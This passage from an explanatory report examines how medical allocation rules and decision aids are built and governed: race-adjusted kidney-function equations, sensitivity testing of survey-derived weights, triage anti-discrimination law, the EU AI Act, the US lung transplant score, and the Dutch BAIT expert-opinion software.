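A harmful feature can also enter a rule through a medical measurement. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For about two decades, the standard US equations also raised the estimate for Black patients, by 15.9% in the 2009 version, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

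In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 was given an adjusted estimate of 20.9 and didn't qualify, while a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test did. The Black patient qualified only once the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3. If it was falling by two points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 delayed the Black patient by about 16 months.

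A task force of two US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race in 2021. The national transplant network banned the race adjustment in 2022, and the following year it required hospitals to restore the waiting time Black candidates had lost. By March 2024, more than 14,000 candidates had regained an average of about two years.

Researchers had checked the equations against measured kidney function, so an accuracy test would not have caught the problem. The harm came from decisions based on the estimate. A designer who puts "kidney function" or "expected survival" into a rule should find out how doctors calculate it, and the hospital should keep comparing results between groups for as long as it uses the rule.

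### Small changes in the weights

Weights estimated from a survey would differ slightly with a different sample of respondents. Suppose a rule gives 0.3 points for each year waited and 0.1 for each year of life gained. One patient has waited six years and would gain ten, so she scores 2.8. Another has waited three years and would gain 20, so he scores 2.9. If the weight on waiting rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the order reverses. It also reverses if the doctor's estimate of 20 years is two years too high, so the rule needs testing for errors in the medical estimates as well as in the weights.

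To see how often this happens, the developer can draw several hundred new samples from the original respondents, fit the weights to each sample and rank the waiting list again. If many patients near the cut-off change places, the survey can't support the rule's ranking of them. The hospital could then treat two patients as tied when their order varies across the samples, and break the tie using a criterion it has justified separately.

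### Overriding the program and contesting it

Hospitals usually promise that a clinician will make the final decision. Developers can test this by giving staff realistic cases with planted errors, such as an out-of-date prognosis, and counting how many of the wrong recommendations they reverse. If staff accept most of them, the clinician's review is not an effective safeguard, and doctors are deferring to the machine, as Wallach predicted. The hospital should also check which patients benefit from overrides, because even a fair rule will produce unfair results if doctors mostly make exceptions for confident, well-connected patients.

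To appeal a decision, patients need to know which features counted and what the program had recorded about them. The reviewer must be able to do more than run the program again on the same data, and must be able to change the result in time. A donated kidney can't be stored long enough for a committee to hear an appeal, so patients on a waiting list should be able to check and correct their records in advance. In an emergency department there may be no time even for that, so it is more important to publish the rule beforehand and review decisions afterwards.

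The public seems to want this kind of control, though the evidence on allocation is thin. Most people in the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues wanted substantial human oversight. The Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) studies attitudes to regulation on a much larger scale, using nationally representative polling and a public deliberation across the UK. Designers should ask about oversight in the same survey as the dilemmas, because some respondents may accept a set of weights only if a doctor can depart from them.

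### Verdicts that the law overrides

Anti-discrimination law restricts the use of some features in decision rules, no matter how many respondents favour them. The table compares the majority views in the UK ventilator survey with German constitutional law and with the changes Utah made to its pandemic guidelines after a civil-rights complaint. British hospitals are subject to Britain's own equality law, but the comparison shows how easily a popular verdict can conflict with anti-discrimination law.

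| Patient whom most respondents favoured | Share | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life expectancy | 78–83% | Utah removed long-term life expectancy; the German court allows only short-term survival |
| Needs the ventilator for less time | 88–94% | Utah removed duration of need |
| Less frail | 60–69% | The German court warned that judgements of frailty can disadvantage disabled people |
| No profound learning disability | 74% | Disability discrimination in both countries |

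People with severe disabilities brought the German case because they feared that doctors would pass them over if COVID-19 filled the intensive-care wards. According to the court's press release, *The legislator must take effective measures ensuring that persons with disabilities* (2021), the court held that parliament had failed in its duty to protect them, and that the law must make doctors consider only a patient's short-term chance of surviving the acute illness. Professional guidelines already prohibited ranking patients by disability, but they treated frailty and serious additional illnesses as signs of a poor outlook. The court thought doctors might confuse a disability with such an illness, or assume that disabled patients recover less well. The headnotes of the order, BVerfG (2021) (the court's German initials), prohibit indirect as well as direct discrimination, so a rule that counted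 working hours could be challenged.

Parliament responded in December 2022 with a statute on triage during epidemics. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could not consider disability, age or frailty, two experienced doctors normally had to agree on each decision, and nobody could withdraw treatment from a patient already receiving it. Many respondents in the UK survey would have allowed withdrawing treatment in this way. Doctors complained that the statute interfered with their freedom to practise, and in November 2025 the court declared it void.

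In that ruling, the court decided only that the federal parliament had no power to pass such a law. It did not examine the criteria themselves or permit hospitals to count disability. The duty to protect disabled patients still stands, and the German states may legislate. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities urged the states to agree on uniform rules at once. Without uniform rules, the limits on a triage program could differ between states.

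In the United States, regulators acted on complaints. The federal health department's civil-rights office warned hospitals in March 2020 that they could not give disabled or older people the lowest priority for care. Alabama withdrew its ventilator policy on 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* describes the resolution as the office's first enforcement action since the warning.

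Utah went further. *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) reports that, besides making the changes in the table, the state replaced blanket exclusions based on age or disability with individual assessment, and barred hospitals from reassigning ventilators that patients bring with them. It also told hospitals to adjust their score for predicting short-term survival when a disability would distort it. JD Supra reports that advocates had objected to SOFA, a common score of this kind, because it can give a worse score to disabled people who are likely to survive. Part of the score depends on how well a patient speaks and moves, which a lifelong disability can affect. Utah revised its guidelines voluntarily and the office made no finding of liability, so the settlement shows how the office read the law but is not a court ruling.

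Later US rules address software directly. The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* forbids health providers from discriminating through such tools. It also requires reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability. A search limited to those inputs could miss a tool that uses working hours, which don't measure disability, but the general prohibition would still apply. A court struck out the gender-identity provisions of the wider rule in 2025. The health department, HHS, confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, age and disability.

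A separate 2024 rule bars limiting care with any tool that gives less value to extending a life because of disability, according to the federal disability agency ACL. A lawsuit by several states removed other provisions of the rule in 2026 but not this one, according to the disability-rights organisation DREDF. HHS has said it plans to reconsider parts of the rule, so hospitals should check the current text.

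### The EU AI Act and emergency triage

The EU's AI Act regulates how developers build and check a system more than which features it may use. It classifies emergency patient triage as high-risk, so developers must assess and reduce risks to health and fundamental rights, and provide for human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that sets the order of patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. A tool that estimates healing times to help manage hospital beds falls outside the triage category. Having a human approve each decision is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class. A tool that only shows rescuers where casualties are and how warm their bodies are, without ranking them, can be exempt.

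A program that ranks a kidney waiting list isn't doing emergency triage, but it might still be high-risk as a medical device or because it determines access to a public service. A short, readable rule isn't automatically exempt, since the amended Act's list of AI types includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The rules for triage systems that are not medical devices were due in August 2026, and those for medical devices in August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both:

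- Triage systems that are not medical devices must comply from 2 December 2027.
- Triage systems that count as high-risk because they are medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028.
- Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The dates for medical devices may matter less than they appear to, because the Commission has proposed making the EU's medical-device rules the main framework for them instead, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). Developers also lack most of the technical standards for complying. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. A hospital that buys a triage program before December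 2027 will therefore have to ask for most of these tests itself.

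## Judgement surveys behind organ allocation and hospital decision aids in use

Two projects have put people's collected judgements to more practical use than the studies described so far. The US transplant network surveyed patients and professionals while it designed the score that ranks people waiting for a lung. A Dutch company builds software that shows doctors what percentage of their colleagues would choose each option for a patient. Neither system makes moral decisions autonomously, because the lung score comes from a published formula and the software only gives doctors a percentage to consider.

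### From 36 classes to one lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing out donated organs in the United States. In 2024, 3,710 people joined its lung waiting list and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*.

Until 2023, the network's program sorted lung patients into 36 classes by features such as blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked them individually only within a class. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, explain the problem with these boundaries. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor, with a compatible blood type, could not overtake a much less urgent patient 249 miles away whose blood type was identical to the donor's. The new system, called continuous distribution, abolishes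 the classes. Each patient gets a score out of 100:

score = (weight of urgency × patient's urgency rating) + (weight of survival × patient's survival rating) + …

Ratings run from 0 to 100. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so a patient with an urgency rating of 75.6 gets 18.9 points for it.

Medical data can supply the ratings, but the weights depend on values. UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network, wanted a method that separated clinical decisions from ethical ones. It chose the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980. Respondents compare pairs of allocation goals rather than pairs of patients.

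### How comparisons of goals become percentages

For each pair of goals, the respondent says which matters more, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). For example, a respondent might say that urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as short travel, and that survival is five times as important as short travel. These answers are not quite consistent, because the first two imply that survival is three times as important as short travel. One standard way to reconcile them is to multiply the numbers in each goal's row of the comparison table, take the cube root of the product, and divide it by the sum of all three cube roots.

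| Goal | Against urgency | Against survival | Against short travel | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 58% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 | 34% |
| Short travel | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.32 | 8% |

If the respondent had answered three instead of five, the weights would have been exactly 60%, 30% and 10%.

The lung exercise had six goals and therefore 15 pairs. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part and spent about eight minutes each on it. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of them, and the patient group, mostly transplant recipients and their families, made up 31%. The main results give six groups equal influence, whatever their size, so hospital staff and patients were three quarters of the respondents but had a third of the influence. The general public and three smaller groups of professionals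 had the rest. Alcorn told the committee in charge of the policy not to treat the exercise as a public opinion survey.

Comparing goals in the abstract also has a drawback, because a weight has a definite meaning only when people know the range it covers. One option, "Prioritize sickest candidate first to reduce waiting list mortality", didn't specify how much sicker one patient was than another. An analysis of the old rules put the weight of distance at 81%, but it compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. The weight was far lower over more realistic distances.

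### How much the survey moved the weights

The members of the lung committee did the same exercise. The table compares their answers with the old rules, the wider survey and the weights that took effect in 2023. All figures are percentages.

| Goal | Old rules | Committee's answers | Survey | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
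| Priority for under-18s | 4 (for adults, if the donor was an adult) | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| Biology that makes matching harder | 5 | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Priority for past living donors | – | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Efficient placement, mainly short travel | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

(The committee's column adds up to only 91. Its figure for biology is probably a misprint for 19, which would also fit the split between equity and utility that Alcorn reports.)

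The adopted weights are much closer to the survey results than to the old rules, but this doesn't show that the survey caused the change. In its own answers, the committee had already cut the weight of travel to 9% and given children more priority than the survey respondents did.

The survey's clearest effect was on the balance between urgency and survival. The old formula counted urgency twice as much as survival, and the committee, in its answers, favoured urgency even more. Survey respondents weighted the two about equally. When asked about this balance separately, members of the general public gave survival a weight of 64% and urgency 36%. Miller and Alcorn say the committee included equal weights in its simulations to test this preference.

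In the second round of simulations, with 10% for efficiency, equal weights cut waiting-list deaths from 435 to 260. Counting urgency twice as much cut them further, to 231. But equal weights of 25% produced the best combined survival before and after transplant, and the committee adopted them.

The survey had asked about survival for one year after a transplant, and some respondents objected in written comments that this was too short. The committee switched to five years, partly for that reason. The change was probably an improvement, but the weight people had given to one-year survival no longer applied to the measure in the score.

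Simulations also limited how the committee could sensibly use the survey. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that a weight above 10% for blood type risked overcompensating, leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B. The committee gave 5% each to blood type, height, and antibodies that rule out many donors.

The committee overruled the respondents on past living donors and gave them a weight of 5%, because they very rarely need a lung and a higher weight would have meant reducing the weight of another goal. The survey average was also misleading, because staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked past donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

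The paper that went to the network's board gives different survey results from Alcorn's. It says respondents wanted urgency and survival to make up about a quarter of the score each, and biology about 40%. Alcorn's figures are 18%, 19% and 18% respectively. Different ways of averaging may explain part of the gap. The survey influenced which options the committee tested more than it influenced the final numbers.

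### Lung patients since 2023

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. OPTN (2024) compared the following year with the year before. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, and deaths or removals for being too sick fell from 24 to 17. The simulations had correctly forecast fewer deaths but wrongly forecast a lower transplant rate. A later summary, OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, reports that six-month survival after transplant was unchanged. Fewer than ten past living donors had joined the list, and all of them received transplants, so the 5% weight for past donors seems to have been enough.

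These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed besides the score. The OPTN/SRTR data report for 2024 describes a large increase in available donors, which would raise the transplant rate under almost any rule.

HealthDay's *Women continue to be less likely to receive lung transplants than men* reports a study of 6,878 patients in which women's adjusted transplant rate rose from 0.68 times men's before the change to 0.84 times afterwards. The network also had to modify how the score treats blood type, which neither the survey nor the simulations had got right the first time. Transplant rates for type O patients rose after that modification.

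In 2026 the network cited its emergency powers to replace the 2023 lung score with a new version. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group campaigning against the new policy, the lung committee had voted unanimously in November 2025 not to change the points. The foundation also says the network left out clinical modelling. The usual process of consultation and simulation did not prevent the earlier weights from being replaced.

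The network's board adopted continuous distribution in 2018 as the framework for other organs as well as lungs. Plans for kidneys, livers and hearts were still in development in 2025, and none seems to have taken effect since, so the results so far come only from lung allocation.

### Software that predicts what colleagues would do

Caspar Chorus, a professor of choice behaviour at Delft University of Technology, co-founded the company Councyl to supply colleagues' opinions when a doctor has no time to ask for them. His example is an intensive-care doctor who must decide at night whether to admit a COVID-19 patient. In *Smart software assistant knows what your colleagues would do*, an undated interview by Diemel, he says Councyl has had about ten paying customers. Its market also includes mortgage lenders and benefits offices.

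The method is called behavioural artificial intelligence technology, or BAIT. ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues (2021), in *BAIT*, describe five steps:

1. A few experts define the decision and list the factors that might affect it.
2. The developers choose the form of the statistical model.
3. A larger group of experts judges invented cases that combine the factors in different ways.
4. The developers fit a choice model, much like those fitted to the kidney surveys, to estimate how much each factor counts.
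5. The experts see the weights, and the model can then assess new cases.

A doctor enters the facts about a new patient and sees a statement such as "91% of experts would advise surgery". Green and red shading shows which facts raise or lower the figure.

The first application was the decision whether to operate on premature babies with necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys the intestine. When drugs fail, a baby will die without surgery, but up to half of those who have the operation die during it or soon after, and many survivors have lasting disabilities. Doctors must advise the parents to choose surgery or comfort care. In the pilot, 15 experts each judged 35 invented cases.

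van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023), in *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*, repeated the experiment across the Netherlands. They invited 109 experts, and 62 took part. The outlook from a brain scan counted most, making up 20% of the total importance of the 14 factors. The parents' wishes made up about 9%. By the model's weights, if experts were evenly split on a baby whose parents wanted comfort care, 79% would advise surgery for the same baby if the parents wanted it. Surgeons recommended operating in 62% of cases and neonatologists in 57%. Among the four largest centres, the rate ranged from 53% to 63%, so a baby's chance of surgery may depend partly on the hospital.

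A third application concerns adults in intensive care. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, invited 75 doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals, and 36 judged 25 cases. The doctors could continue life support, continue it for a trial week or withdraw it. Age and the patient's or family's values were among the strongest influences. In the planning sessions, doctors had suggested that the expected length of stay would matter, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. This supports one of the arguments for BAIT, that experts often can't say accurately how they decide. However, the invented cases gave no diagnosis, which a doctor at the bedside would normally know.

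### The test on 40 real babies

Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025), in *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, compared BAIT with past decisions at the university hospital in Groningen. They gave two models the details of 20 babies who had had surgery and 20 who had received comfort care. The model based on the judgements of 17 local experts matched 85% of the decisions, and the nationwide model matched 80%.

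These figures overstate how well the models matched the actual decisions. Turning a percentage of experts into a yes or no requires a cut-off, and the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, using the same 40 babies. The nationwide model's cut-off was 89%, so a baby counted as a case for comfort care even if the model estimated that 88% of experts would have operated. A doctor who saw 88% on the screen would be unlikely to read it as support for comfort care. For at least 15 of the 20 babies who received comfort care, the nationwide model estimated that most experts would have operated. With a cut-off of 50%, it would have matched at most 25 of the 40 decisions, or 63%.

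Part of the gap arises because Groningen's experts recommended surgery less often than experts elsewhere. Hypothetical cases may also not show how doctors respond to real parents. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the parents' wishes seemed to influence the actual decisions more than the model predicted. The clinicians who coded the records could also have known what happened to each baby, which may have made the agreement look closer than it would be for new patients.

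The models' agreement with past decisions doesn't show that the models or the decisions were right. Both models classified three babies as cases for comfort care, but the parents wanted surgery and the doctors operated. Two of the babies died, and the third survived and had normal cognitive development at age two.

Verhoeven and colleagues planned a study in several Dutch hospitals, in which doctors would enter details of new patients. None of these hospital studies measured how using BAIT affects doctors' decisions or patients. BAIT is a working product, but its clinical benefit is still unproven.

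### Whether colleagues' choices amount to ethical advice

ten Broeke and colleagues draw a careful line here. In their view, guidelines tell a doctor what they should do, whereas BAIT describes what a pool of experts would do. That makes it a prediction and not a judgement, and Chorus likewise says that the doctor has no obligation to follow it.

The prediction may still be useful. Thoral and colleagues note that, under many professional rules and related laws, the profession's standard determines whether a treatment is futile. If 91% of intensive-care doctors would withdraw life support, a doctor who wants to continue has some reason to check whether they have missed something. The figure can also protect patients from one doctor's unusual views.

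But a profession's standard is more than a count of its members' choices. None of the 91% has examined this patient, and, as with the kidney models, the weights don't show why a factor such as age counted. Patients and the public might also disagree with the profession as a whole. Thoral and colleagues cite earlier choice experiments in which the general population was more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal, and they recommend testing their model with the public and patient groups.

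*The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis by Vierhout (2024), argues that using BAIT as a norm could make moral decisions conservative, especially if professionals cite it to justify what they do. Councyl's way of updating its models adds to this risk, because the software would learn from choices it had influenced. According to Chorus, it keeps learning from the choices its users enter, which lets it follow new medical knowledge, as it did during the pandemic. Suppose 70% of doctors favour surgery for some type of patient, and at each update a fifth of the dissenters give in to the majority they see on the screen. If each update uses only the latest choices, the majority grows to 76%, then 81%, and reaches 90% after five updates, even though nobody has learned anything new about the patients.

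BAIT is useful evidence about professional opinion, but not ethical advice in itself. It can show a doctor that a case is contested or that their own view is unusual. The reasons for a decision have to come from the doctor, their colleagues and the patient's family.

### Who was asked, who can overrule the result, and how it changes

| | Lung score | BAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 196 volunteers, including patients and the public, and a committee | 15 to 62 medical specialists per experiment |
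| What they judged | Pairs of goals | Invented patients |
| What the result does | Sets the order in which patients get offers | Shows a doctor what colleagues would probably choose |
| Who can overrule it | A review board can grant exceptions | The treating doctor |
| How it changes | Public consultation and a board vote, or emergency powers | Developers refit the model to new choices |

The lung network surveyed a wider range of people than BAIT did, which suits a rule that decides between patients. BAIT's experts know the medicine better, but parents and patients, who have to live with the outcome, appear only as a factor in the invented cases.

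BAIT is easier to overrule than the lung score, because a doctor can ignore its percentage, while a hospital has to apply for an exception if a lung patient's score is unsuitable. Under the 2021 plan, nine members of a 12-person board would consider each request, and they could adjust any part of the score except placement efficiency. Less freedom is reasonable for a waiting list, since every exception moves someone else down.

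Revising the lung score is slow and contentious, but the network normally publishes its reasons and patients can object, whereas a BAIT model can change without anyone arguing for the change. One precaution suggested for METHAD is to have users record their own view before they see the output. This would also help with BAIT if the developers updated the model only with choices recorded that way.
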